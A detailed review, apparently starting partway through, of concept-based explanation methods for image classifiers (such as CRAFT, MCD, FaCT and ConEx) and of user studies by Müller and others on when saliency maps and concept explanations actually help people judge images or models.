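The numerator measures how much the output varies when only concept i changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over many settings of the others. The denominator is the output's variance when all concepts change. The index is 0 for a concept the network ignores and 1 for a concept that alone determines the output.

The index is "total" because it includes effects that arise only in combination with other concepts. For example, if the class score equals the dirt multiplier times the trousers multiplier, each concept has an index of 4/7. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the joint effect, so they are not shares of the prediction, unlike CRP's relevance scores. They also don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score, because variance is never negative.

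Across more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. The Sobol indices therefore better identified the concepts the network depends on.

#### Finding the location

Making a map for one concept requires knowing how each pixel affects the amount of that concept. Standard software can calculate how each pixel affects the activations, but it can't directly differentiate the step from activations to concept amounts, because those amounts come from a search for the best fit rather than from a formula.

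CRAFT solves this with implicit differentiation, which uses the equations that the solution must satisfy. For example, if x is the positive solution of x² = a, differentiating both sides shows that x changes at a rate of 1/(2x) as a changes. It is not necessary to differentiate the steps of the search that found x. The best factorisation similarly satisfies a set of equations F = 0, which gives

∂(U, W, Ū, W̄)/∂A = −(∂₁F)⁻¹ ∂₂F

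Here ∂₁F is the derivative of the equations with respect to the solution, and ∂₂F is their derivative with respect to the activations. Ū and W̄ are auxiliary quantities that keep the numbers from being negative. Combining this result with the network's derivatives links each concept to the pixels, so Grad-CAM or another saliency method can map the concept instead of the class.

Such a map marks the parts of a picture that led the network to detect the concept. The Sobol index measures how much the concept matters for the class as a whole, so a concept with a clear map and a high index could still have had little effect on the class score for a particular picture. CRP's maps reflect the concept's effect on that score because they are computed starting from it.

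The factorisation also has more than one possible solution, so another run might produce different concepts, although Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs. They acknowledge that some concepts are hard to name and that people may read their own expectations into them. CRAFT still improved people's predictions in two of the three scenarios that Colin and colleagues developed.

### A reconstruction instead of a list

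Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022), in *Perception Visualization*, do not separate the activations into concepts at all. They train a second network, called a decoder, to rebuild a picture from the activations in the classifier's last convolutional layer. If the classifier has mistaken one object for another, the rebuilt picture should look like the wrong object. The method shows this picture only in the areas that a saliency map marks as relevant:

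p = (1 − m) + m · y

For each pixel, m is the Grad-CAM value for the chosen class, between 0 and 1, and y is the rebuilt colour. A colour value of 1 is white, so irrelevant areas fade to white.

In one photograph, the classifier mistook a neon sign for a television. The saliency map highlights the sign, and the reconstruction shows a rectangular object like a television screen in its place. This suggests that the classifier needs more training pictures of neon signs. In another photograph, the classifier correctly recognised a chair, but the saliency map also highlights a table. The reconstruction shows a second chair where the table stood.

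A decoder could learn to restore the original picture even when the classifier had misread it, which would hide the error. The researchers therefore train the decoder so that the rebuilt picture not only matches the original's pixels and visible structure but also produces similar activations when run through the classifier. The decoder has no access to earlier layers, which might contain details that the classifier later lost.

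However, the reconstruction is the same for every class, and only the mask m changes. Giulivi and colleagues show a photograph in which Grad-CAM marks almost the same area for "cat" and "laundry basket". Their formula would produce nearly the same picture for both, so the user would still not know which features favoured the cat. The reconstructions are also less clear than photographs. In a survey, they helped people identify the classifier's wrong predictions but made correct ones harder to identify.

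### Contributions that add up to the class score

CRAFT and TCAV do not show how much of a prediction their concepts leave unexplained. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD)*, address this by dividing up the activations completely. They group similar activations and describe each group by its main directions. A concept can thus span several directions instead of one. Whatever lies outside all the concepts goes into a remainder, so that an activation vector a becomes

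a = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ + a_rest

If the network calculates the class score as a weighted sum w · a, the score divides in the same way:

w · a = w · a₁ + w · a₂ + … + w · aₖ + w · a_rest

Each term except the last is one concept's contribution to the score, and the last term is the part of the score that the concepts do not cover. The terms add up to the full score, but people may not be able to understand every term.

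MCD's maps follow the coarse grid of the network's last layers, so they consist of blocks that cut across objects. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, a version that uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to divide pictures into parts with recognisable outlines. Like MCD, it groups the parts by their activations and represents each group by its main directions. In a new picture, it assigns each part to the concept most strongly present in it and colours the part by its contribution to the class score. For the class "tailed frog", one of the concepts was human hands, which often appear in the pictures.

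HU-MCD also changes how the network processes a single part. It passes a mask through the network alongside the picture, instead of filling the part's surroundings with a colour, and each layer discards activations that depend only on the hidden area. The first layer, however, can use a narrow strip around the part, because the procedure could otherwise erase the outline of a small object such as a tyre. If a part covers more than a quarter of the picture, HU-MCD shrinks the mask, because a large background area could otherwise reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

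These maps are easier to read, but the outlines come from SAM, not the classifier. A map may therefore colour a whole wheel when the classifier responded only to the hub. The exact sum also requires that only linear operations follow the chosen layer, so Grobrügge and colleagues cannot calculate exact contributions for concepts in earlier layers.

*FaCT* removes this restriction by changing the classifier. It uses B-cos layers, which have no added constants and whose non-linear part only rescales the weights. For an input x, such a layer calculates

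f(x) = W̃(x) x

The matrix W̃(x) differs from picture to picture, but it is fixed for any one picture. For that picture, a sequence of these layers also multiplies the input by a single matrix, so the output is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs.

FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder between two of the layers. This small network rewrites the activations at each position as a mixture of at most 8, 16 or 32 concepts from a learned list of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only this mixture, so the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation. For one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the class score.

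All classes share the same list of concepts, whereas CRAFT produces a separate list for each class. The shared list helps explain why the network confuses one class with another. In one example, the network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball". Concepts for balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores, while two other concepts each contributed to only one score. An automatic naming method did well on "balls" and "jerseys" but called the concept for people in shirts "rugby" and the one for limbs "flexible", so a concept's name can be wrong even though the arithmetic is exact.

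FaCT cannot explain an existing conventional classifier because it needs B-cos layers and a trained autoencoder. The autoencoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points. Like CRP's relevance scores, the contributions do not predict the effect of removing a concept, in this case because removing it changes the weights in W̃. Still, deleting concepts in order of their contributions lowered the class score faster than deleting them in order of their Sobol indices. In one middle layer, deleting a few concepts sharply lowered accuracy for all classes because these concepts contributed to every decision. Such concepts can have large contributions without helping a user understand why the network chose one class over another.

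### Concepts that a language model proposes

All the methods so far leave a person to name the concepts or supply the examples. ConEx instead starts with names from GPT-4o, a language model that lists visual attributes for each class, such as "long sharp beak" for a green heron. A second model, GroundedSAM, searches for these attributes in pictures and outlines them. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's pictures and passes a test of how well the outlined areas cover the object. For ImageNet, 3,602 concepts remained.

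Elisha and colleagues turn each concept's direction into a map Mₖ of where the network detected it, much as Visual-TCAV does. They then combine this map with LRP, the method on which CRP is based:

Cₖ = Mₖ · Σᵢ max(0, pᵢ) · Rᵢ

Here pᵢ is the concept's weight for channel i, and Rᵢ is that channel's relevance for the class at each position. The result is large only where the concept is present and the associated channels supported the prediction. ConEx measures the concept's influence by blanking out the concept's area and running the network again. If the class probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has lost a quarter of its value, so the concept's weight is 0.25. The final saliency map is the weighted sum of the concept maps.

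On ImageNet pictures classified by a ResNet, ConEx's final map identified influential pixels slightly better than the best conventional saliency map. When the researchers revealed pixels in the order given by each map, the score that summarises the class probability was 59.1 for ConEx and 58.0 for the conventional map. But the final map merges the concepts, so users need the separate maps to see what the network recognised. Blanking out an area also removes everything else in it, which makes it hard to distinguish the influence of two concepts in the same place.

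The greater concern is that the list of names is likely to leave out incidental background features. A language model's description of a safe is unlikely to include a watermark, and the coverage test favours features of the object over its surroundings. Elisha and colleagues see this exclusion as an advantage, but it is a serious drawback for someone who suspects that a classifier relies on the background, because a convincing map of sensible concepts could hide the feature they need to find. ConEx also produces location maps only for convolutional networks.

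### How the methods compare

In the table, "labels" means pictures that people have collected or marked to illustrate a concept.

| Method | Source of concepts | Labels needed? | Classifier retrained? | How location is shown | What the user must interpret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | Network's channels | No | No | Map of each channel's contribution | Reference images, which may have several themes |
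| TCAV | User's examples | Yes | No | Not shown | Whether a class-wide score applies to this picture |
| Visual-TCAV | User's examples | Yes | No | Map of where the concept was detected | Which concepts the user failed to test |
| ACE | Groups of image segments | No | No | Only in the reference images | The common theme of the segments |
| CRAFT | Factorised activations of crops | No | No | Map of what triggered the concept | The theme of the crops and the direction of the effect |
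| Perception visualization | None; shows a reconstruction | No | No, but needs a trained decoder | Reconstruction within the Grad-CAM area | An unclear picture without names |
| HU-MCD | Groups of SAM segments | No | No | Segments coloured by contribution | The common theme of the segments |
| FaCT | Sparse autoencoder | No | Yes, needs a B-cos network and an autoencoder | Exact pixel contributions to each concept | Reference images and concepts common to all classes |
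| ConEx | GPT-4o's list of attributes | No | No | Separate concept maps and a merged map | Whether the names fit and what the list omits |

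## The view that the benefit depends on the task

Romy Müller, a psychologist at TU Dresden who studies how people work with machines, holds that an explanation helps people only if it gives them information that the task requires. On this view, a saliency map should help when people need to know where a classifier found its evidence, and a concept should help when the location does not tell them what that evidence was.

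Colin and colleagues' prediction experiments illustrate this. Saliency maps improved people's predictions with huskies and wolves, where the location of the evidence showed that the classifier relied on the background. They did not help with the two species of fox, where the maps looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong.

### The evidence that Müller collected

In February 2024, Müller searched four databases and then followed citations from the papers she found, which gave her 68 user studies from 52 publications. Each study measured how saliency maps affected people's performance, either in judging an image (image-focused tasks) or in judging the model (AI-focused tasks). She left out studies with simulated explanations and studies that could not separate the benefit of the map from that of the AI's answer. She set no minimum standard for sample size or statistical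 analysis, in order to cover as many conditions as possible. The tasks were AI-focused in 54.4% of the studies, image-focused in 39.7% and both in the rest. Most participants were laypeople looking at everyday pictures.

Saliency maps brought a benefit in 55.3% of the 47 studies in which one group worked without an explanation, had no effect in 70.2% and did harm in 29.8%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a single study can report several outcomes, such as a benefit for one kind of image and harm for another. They also don't reflect the size of an effect, so a study with a large overall benefit and slight harm in one condition counts once in each category. Müller therefore put little weight on the totals and looked for the conditions under which each outcome occurred.

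Another 25 comparisons, some from the same studies, tested saliency maps against an extended version or a different type of explanation. The maps did worse in 76% of them. Müller cautions that researchers often design such studies to show the advantages of a method they have just invented, so the result may be weaker evidence for richer explanations than it appears.

### Tasks about the model

The benefits were most consistent when people had to find a bias or a bug. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues (2020 and 2022), participants who saw saliency maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale. Balayn and colleagues (2022) and Sun and colleagues (2023) interviewed professional developers, who used the maps to form and check hypotheses about the features a model relied on.

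Even here, Adebayo and colleagues' participants did not fully reject the biased models. Some developers stopped searching once a few examples seemed to confirm a problem. Saliency maps helped people judge models that had learned a misleading correlation, but not models with wrong labels in their training data or with reset weights. In those cases, people mostly ignored the maps and relied on the predicted labels. This fits Müller's account, since a wrong label has no location in the image.

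Saliency maps also helped people learn how a model correctly separates two similar classes. The evidence comes from only two publications, one by Colin and colleagues and one by Fel and colleagues. The two teams share members and used the same leaf images.

Saliency maps consistently failed to help people work out why a model confused two classes. Shen and Huang (2020) asked participants to guess which wrong label a classifier had given to a picture, and those who saw saliency maps guessed less accurately. The maps lowered accuracy when two classes looked alike, as Müller's account would predict. They also lowered it when the classifier had associated the background with another class, the kind of error a map should expose. Perhaps participants could see that the background mattered but not which label the model associated with it.

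Contrastive saliency maps might do better with classes that are easily confused. Elisha and colleagues describe these maps, which mark the areas that favour one class over another, such as "sports car" over "convertible". They evaluated the maps by removing the marked pixels and measuring how the gap between the two class probabilities changed, so the effect on people is unknown. If two foxes differ only in the shape of the ear, even a contrastive map would mark the ear without showing that its shape is the difference.

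The results are hardest to reconcile with Müller's view when the task was to understand which parts of an image influenced the model. Saliency maps show exactly this, yet the findings were mixed. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that the maps helped people recognise which features a network used, but not how those features affected its predictions. Of five publications that tested maps for models that answer questions about pictures, one found a benefit, one found none, and three found that the result depended on other factors, such as whether the model was right. Müller accepts that an explanation can suit the task well and still not help.

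### Tasks about the image

Saliency maps gave little help to people who classified images themselves. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked participants whether everyday objects matched a given label, and the maps did not improve their answers. Most people recognise such objects at a glance, so they don't need a hint about where to look. Two publications reported benefits in simple classification, but against very weak baselines. In one, the classes had names such as "class 1" and "class 2", so the maps were the only clue, and the researchers compared the results with random guessing.

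Harder images did not make the maps more useful. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to estimate ages from faces, a task where everyone knows to look at the wrinkles but has difficulty turning them into a number. For dog breeds that participants did not know well, Nguyen and colleagues found no overall benefit, and the maps made people less accurate on images altered to deceive the classifier. Müller suspects that participants who could not judge the breed themselves took the map as a reason to agree with the AI. Among experts, saliency maps usually did not improve doctors' diagnoses, and naval specialists searching sonar images for mines became slower but not more accurate.

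The exception was learning to classify images. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) taught people to distinguish butterflies, eye diseases and Chinese characters, and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) did the same with birds. Learners who saw a map of the decisive areas after each practice image later classified new images more accurately than those who practised without maps. Beginners do not know which part of a butterfly's wing to compare, but they can see the difference once someone points to it.

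Müller expects that saliency maps could also help people search for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a suitcase, which is the image-focused task that best fits her theory. Research on visual inspection that long predates current explanation methods found that correct highlights improve detection and wrong ones impair it. But her review contains no evidence on whether saliency maps help with search, because the relevant studies compared people who had both the AI's answer and a map with people who had neither.

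### When the model is right and when it is wrong

In AI-focused tasks, saliency maps mostly helped when the model was wrong, and made no difference or did harm when it was right. Yang and colleagues (2021) attribute this to people's tendency to assume that an image is as easy for a model as it is for them. If the map marks an odd area, they realise that the model may be wrong about a picture they recognised at once. In their experiment, maps helped people anticipate errors on familiar images but made them worse at anticipating correct predictions.

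The fox experiment seems to contradict this pattern, because the maps did not help with the classifier's errors there. Müller attributes the difference to the cause of the errors. A map can show that a model used the background, but when a model confuses two similar animals, the map highlights a sensible area whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Müller found the opposite in image-focused tasks, where saliency maps helped only when the model was right. Sayres and colleagues (2019) had doctors grade photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Explanations made the doctors more accurate only when the model's prediction was correct. The maps also improved the grading of diseased eyes but led doctors to see disease in healthy ones. In these tasks, people use the map as a guide to the image, so a map for a wrong prediction can point them to the wrong evidence.

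In one favourable example from *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, the AI correctly diagnosed Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, from a photograph. Clinicians who saw explanations improved their diagnosis more than those who saw only the AI's answer. A medical expert noted that the saliency map emphasised the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The map showed the location, and the clinicians knew from their training how to interpret it. The researchers picked this photograph because the two groups differed so much on it, so it is not evidence of a general effect.

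Müller offers little support for the image-focused half of the pattern. Apart from the retina study, she cites four publications on learning, and she classifies two of them (Colin and colleagues, and Fel and colleagues) elsewhere as AI-focused. The abstract of the 2025 journal version no longer mentions the reversal, only a strong influence of AI accuracy.

More recent medical research gives this view some support. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on decisions, six had mixed results, often because explanations raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. However, Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of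 those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

### Does the map have to be correct?

Müller was surprised to find that the quality of a saliency map rarely affected performance. For example, Chu and colleagues' participants estimated ages equally well with normal and distorted maps. Müller argues that quality cannot matter if people do not need the map. If so, a wrong map should worsen performance on a task that people cannot solve without one.

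Baer and colleagues designed such a task, although with curves instead of images. Each curve had 200 points of random fluctuation, with an added peak or valley 30 points wide. The simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and those with an added valley to class B. Random fluctuation produced bumps of a similar size, so participants needed a coloured overlay to find the decisive stretch. The overlay marked this stretch but didn't show whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants had to read that from the curve and learn which shape belonged to which class.

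The 200 participants were divided among four levels of correctness, with the overlay covering 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive stretch. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of the overlay | Average accuracy | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
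| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower with 70% correct overlays than with fully correct ones (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2 points). Reducing correctness from 100% to 85% could have changed accuracy by between a loss of 14.8 points and a gain of 1.7, so the experiment does not settle whether small errors matter. Reducing it from 70% to 55% made little difference, probably because participants were already close to guessing.

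The averages do not show the split among the 51 participants with fully correct overlays. Of these, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did no better than chance. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the curve beneath them, when asked what the AI had used. Knowing exactly where to look was therefore not enough to ensure good predictions, as many people never worked out what to look for. Concepts are supposed to provide that information, but Baer and colleagues did not test whether a label such as "peak" would have helped.

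They also had no group without an overlay, so it is unclear whether the poor overlays misled people or failed to inform them. With photographs, people can use what they already know about animals or objects, so an incorrect map may do less harm.

### Does the principle hold beyond saliency maps?

If Müller is right, the same type of explanation should help in one task and not in another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found this contrast between visual puzzles and verbal logic questions. In the puzzles, people inferred the missing panel of a pattern. Their accuracy was 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation from a language model or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference. In the logic questions, accuracy was 48.5% with the AI's answer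 alone and 72.5% with a written explanation as well.

The heatmap's failure fits Müller's account, because a heatmap can mark the panels that influenced the AI but not the relation between them, which the solution depends on. The contrast between the written explanations is harder to interpret, because Cohen and colleagues used different language models for the two tasks and each condition had only 20 participants. In a separate experiment with 27 people, they found no sign that an explanation's effect depended on whether the AI was right, but the experiment was too small to rule out the reversal Müller describes.

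*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) adds to Müller's principle the condition that an explanation must contain information people do not already have. The paper reanalyses two experiments in which an AI helped people judge texts. Explanations made people more accurate at spotting deceptive texts, but hardly more accurate at deciding whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, even an ideal decision-maker would have done little better with people's own judgements and the explanations than with the judgements alone. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. A concept such as "fur" would not do this if every viewer could already see that the marked area was fur and that fur was what counted.

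Averages over many tasks cannot confirm or refute the principle. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments on AI-supported decisions, not limited to images. Explanations improved performance little beyond the AI's answer alone, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. This result would be expected both if explanations were generally useless and if each type helped only in some tasks.

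### The studies that combined "where" and "what"

Six publications in Müller's review combined saliency maps with concept-based explanations. She reports that the combination was more helpful than ordinary saliency maps in all six, and considers it one of the most promising research directions. Four are by the developers of CRP, CRAFT, perception visualization and TCAV. The other two are by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), who showed people a score for each concept in the image, and Qi and colleagues (2021), who showed a separate map for each feature.

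The table lists what participants did in each publication and how Müller's appendix records the result.

| Publication | Participants' task | Focus | Combination better than ordinary maps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | Report whether the model used a data artefact | AI | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Report whether the model used a data artefact | AI | Yes |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Decide whether to recommend the model | AI | Yes |
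| Fel and colleagues | Predict the model's output | AI | In two of three experiments |
| Giulivi and colleagues | Predict the model's output | AI | Only for incorrect predictions |
| Qi and colleagues | Sort images of birds and cancer cells into groups | Image | Yes |

According to the appendix, which is less favourable than the summary, Fel and colleagues' combination did not help people understand why a model confused two classes. This result is hard to reconcile with Müller's account, under which a concept should help with this task because location alone is not enough. A concept may still be too coarse to explain the confusion, for instance if it identifies an ear but not the shape that distinguishes the two species.

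The mix of tasks matters just as much. Five of the six publications used AI-focused tasks, on which ordinary saliency maps already tend to do well. The sixth, by Qi and colleagues, used an image-focused task, but a borderline one. It tested whether people could group images the way the AI did, which is partly a question about the AI. Their explanation also consisted of several maps, so participants had to work out for themselves what each feature was. None of the six tested whether a combined explanation helps someone make a correct diagnosis or identify a species.

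Kim and colleagues' study may not belong in the group for another reason, which is that TCAV identifies the concepts behind a prediction without showing where they appear in the image. A reader would have to consult the original papers to learn which comparisons the researchers made and whether the benefit came from the concept, the location or the combination of the two.

### How much weight the review can bear

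Only 52.9% of the studies in Müller's review reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, so some of the benefits and null effects she counted may be due to chance. Weak methods can also inflate results. Haag (2024) calculated how much explanations improved performance over the AI's answer alone in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, an earlier version of his meta-analysis. The gain was 0.38 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.07 in those with a low risk. Müller did not rate studies for risk of bias, so readers cannot tell whether the positive results in her review come mainly from the weaker ones.

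The cognitive requirement, the central idea of the review, is also Müller's own inference. Papers state what participants had to do but seldom what they had to work out, and she developed her categories while reading the results. This makes the argument partly circular, because it is easy to conclude that a task required knowledge of the location when maps helped, and that it required something else when they did not. She used one category, "interpreting features", for image tasks that fitted no other. She acknowledges that the categories are open to interpretation and that even AI-focused and image-focused tasks can be hard to tell apart.

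For a stronger test, researchers could give people the same explanations in several tasks that look alike but require different information. They would specify in advance what each task requires and predict where each explanation should help. Müller also proposes comparing different ways of showing the "what", such as reference images and reconstructions, in closely matched tasks. Such experiments would still depend on people interpreting the concepts as intended. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) reports her later experiments on this problem.

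## The view that concept explanations are easily misread

A concept can supply missing information only if people interpret it correctly. Current methods all show the user example images, a name or a list of scores, from which the user has to infer what the network has recognised. People may misjudge why the area highlighted by a saliency map mattered, and when a concept is added, they can also misread the concept. This second error may be harder to notice. When a map only marks an ear, it is obvious that the reason is missing, but adding the label "pointed ear" appears to supply the reason even if the label is wrong.

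This objection applies even if CRP measures a channel's relevance correctly, because the reader still has to recognise what the example images have in common, understand how much that concept contributed to the prediction, and judge whether a sound model would rely on it.

### Lists of named concepts

Concept names seem to spare people from having to find a common theme in pictures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied explanations made up of concept names and weights. For one photograph a scene classifier labelled "bedroom", the explanation was a sum of 37 concepts. A bed added 4.2 to the bedroom score, a coffee table subtracted 1.5 and sky added 1.3.

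To find out how many concepts people can handle, the researchers recruited 125 participants online and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts for four possible scene classes. For each of ten photographs, they marked which concepts were present, and the software updated each class's score as they did. The fourth group saw ten example images per class instead. Everyone then chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

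| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model's output | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | Not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept groups, the researchers calculated accuracy from the concepts people marked. They used only photographs for which the correct concepts gave the model's class the highest score, so anyone who recognised every concept would have reached 100%. Software did the arithmetic, so all the errors came from missing a concept or seeing one that was not there. The concept groups were less than five percentage points more accurate than the group with example images, a small gap compared with the standard deviation of more than 20 points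 within each group.

Participants then saw how many of the model's predictions explanations of each length could account for, and chose the length they preferred. Given five options, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32. This limit reflects people's preferences more than their ability, because even the group with 8 concepts missed more than a quarter of those present.

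CRP's display for the Northern Flicker had only five concepts, and its maps showed where to look for each one, which should make recognition easier. The experiment cannot confirm this because no group saw the concepts' locations.

### Names that suggest the wrong explanation

A list of concepts can mislead people even when they recognise every concept on it. Many methods that use named concepts need a collection of images in which people have labelled objects and parts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two such collections. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with one collection, and a plaything and a road with the other.

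Of 123 individual units in the network, 60 also received very different names from the two collections, including one that was "pool table" in the first and "horse" in the second. The directions TCAV found for the same concept differed too, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would naturally take it as a description of the model, although it depended heavily on the choice of images.

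Named concepts can also lead people to imagine reasoning steps that the network may not have taken. If an explanation lists "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" for the class "bathroom", readers may conclude that the network first recognised these objects and then inferred the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this, because many of the concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. They measured how well a classifier could detect each concept, adjusting for how common it was. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. All five concepts that one method gave for "bathroom" scored lower than "bathroom" itself.

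The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the class scores came from a network trained to recognise them, while the concept scores came from simple classifiers that used the features of an existing network. Still, a network that cannot reliably detect a shower is unlikely to have identified a bathroom by its shower. It may have responded to tiles or white surfaces that often appear in the same pictures.

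CRP avoids this particular problem because its concepts are the network's own channels, but its reference images still depend on the choice of dataset.

### Useful generalisations and mistakes

Example images raise a different difficulty because they never match the explained image exactly, and some mismatches are signs of a good model. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a person walking on railway tracks as dangerous, and its concept images show people walking, standing and sitting on tracks. The classifier may have learned that being on the tracks is dangerous whatever the person is doing. If the images instead show people walking in many different places, it probably hasn't learned that the tracks are what makes the scene dangerous.

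In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller tested whether people notice this difference. She showed 33 participants explanations from an AI that supposedly classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. Each explanation combined a heatmap over the relevant people in the scene with five image snippets beside it, which supposedly showed what the AI had recognised there. Participants then rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. Müller had assembled all the explanations by hand, without using an actual AI.

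The experiment covered six kinds of scene and five kinds of concept. The examples in the table are for a person walking on the tracks, but the ratings are averages over all the scenes.

| Type of concept | What the five snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
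| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Participants clearly responded to the concepts. They gave much lower ratings when the snippets did not preserve the person's relation to the tracks, and the lowest when only the clothes matched. But they rated the generalisation below the precise match and no higher than the set in which every snippet showed the same wrong action. Müller had expected them to rate generalisations as highly as precise matches and higher than wrong actions.

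She offers three possible reasons. People may not have noticed the actions, which appeared in fewer than 40% of the names they wrote for the concepts. They may have assumed that the AI was supposed to find the most similar images possible, since those who commented on how well the snippets matched the scene usually found them too imprecise and never too precise. Finally, the precise concepts may already have varied enough, since the people in them differed in clothing, posture and surroundings.

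The participants may also have had a good reason to rate wrong actions fairly highly. Their task was to rate how well the AI judged danger, and a person standing on the tracks is in about as much danger as one walking there, so confusing the two actions is a minor fault. This does not explain why they rated generalisations lower than precise matches.

Whether participants agreed with the AI's decision affected their ratings even more than the type of concept did. When they agreed, even concepts that referred only to clothing received average ratings of 44.3 for "dangerous" and 50.5 for "not dangerous". When they disagreed, precise concepts averaged 40.7 and 33.1. The instructions allowed participants to take the decision into account, so these ratings were not errors. But they suggest that an AI can get a decent rating for reaching a correct answer for a bad reason, which is what explanations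 are supposed to expose.

### When a closer match is a warning sign

Müller's first experiment looked at variation in a feature somewhat relevant to danger, but the problem is clearer with an irrelevant feature. If five images that activate a model in a similar way all show a person close to the tracks, the distance probably matters to the model. If they also share a background, the background may matter too, because a model that ignored it should respond similarly to scenes from other places. The more closely matched set of images then suggests a worse model, because the background is irrelevant to danger.

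A model can depend on the background in two ways. In overfitting, it learns incidental details of its training images in addition to the relevant features. In shortcut learning, it uses an incidental feature instead of the relevant ones, because they usually occurred together in training. Either way, the model may fail when the surroundings change. For example, some classifiers don't recognise a cow on a beach, and others label an empty green field as containing sheep.

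Readers also need to know something about the dataset to draw this conclusion from example images. If nearly all its pictures of people close to the tracks come from one place, the same background will keep appearing in the examples whether or not the model uses it.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested how people respond to such repetition. Their 59 participants again evaluated a simulated AI that had supposedly decided whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Participants said whether they agreed with the decision, then saw five concept images without a saliency map and rated the AI from 0 to 100.

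The researchers varied four features independently: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person faced, the person's action and the background. Each feature matched the classified image in either all five concept images or only two or three. This gives 16 combinations, and every participant rated all of them over 128 trials. The pictures came from a railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only in ways that had no bearing on danger.

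| Feature | Rating when it was the same in all images | Rating when it varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants preferred a match in each of the three relevant features. An ideal evaluator would have given higher ratings when the background varied, but the participants' ratings for varied and matching backgrounds showed only a small difference, which was not statistically significant. For 40 of the 59 participants, the average ratings for the two kinds of background were less than five points apart, so the small overall difference was not due to strong opposing preferences cancelling out. Of the rest, 14 preferred the same background and five preferred a varied one.

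The results for combinations of features were more worrying. When the distance, direction and action all matched, the background made no difference to the ratings, so participants did not give lower ratings to the pattern that overfitting would produce. In two of the combinations where the distance varied, they gave significantly higher ratings if the background stayed the same, which is the pattern to expect from a model that has learned the background as a shortcut. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have wanted at least something to match.

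Another possible reason is that people answered an easier question. They may have asked whether the repeated background was relevant to danger, rather than what it revealed about the AI, and ignored it after deciding it was irrelevant. In an earlier experiment by Müller, participants knew that an AI could only detect people and could not judge danger, but they still rated it lower when the people it missed were in danger.

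A simple warning did not solve the problem. A video shown before the experiment explained that concept images can be too similar, which casts doubt on the AI's ability to recognise other images. The video used a dog classifier as its example, and participants may not have applied the lesson to railway scenes. Real explanations could be even harder to interpret, because all five images in the experiment had the same background, whereas a real model's images might share only a rural setting or sunny weather.

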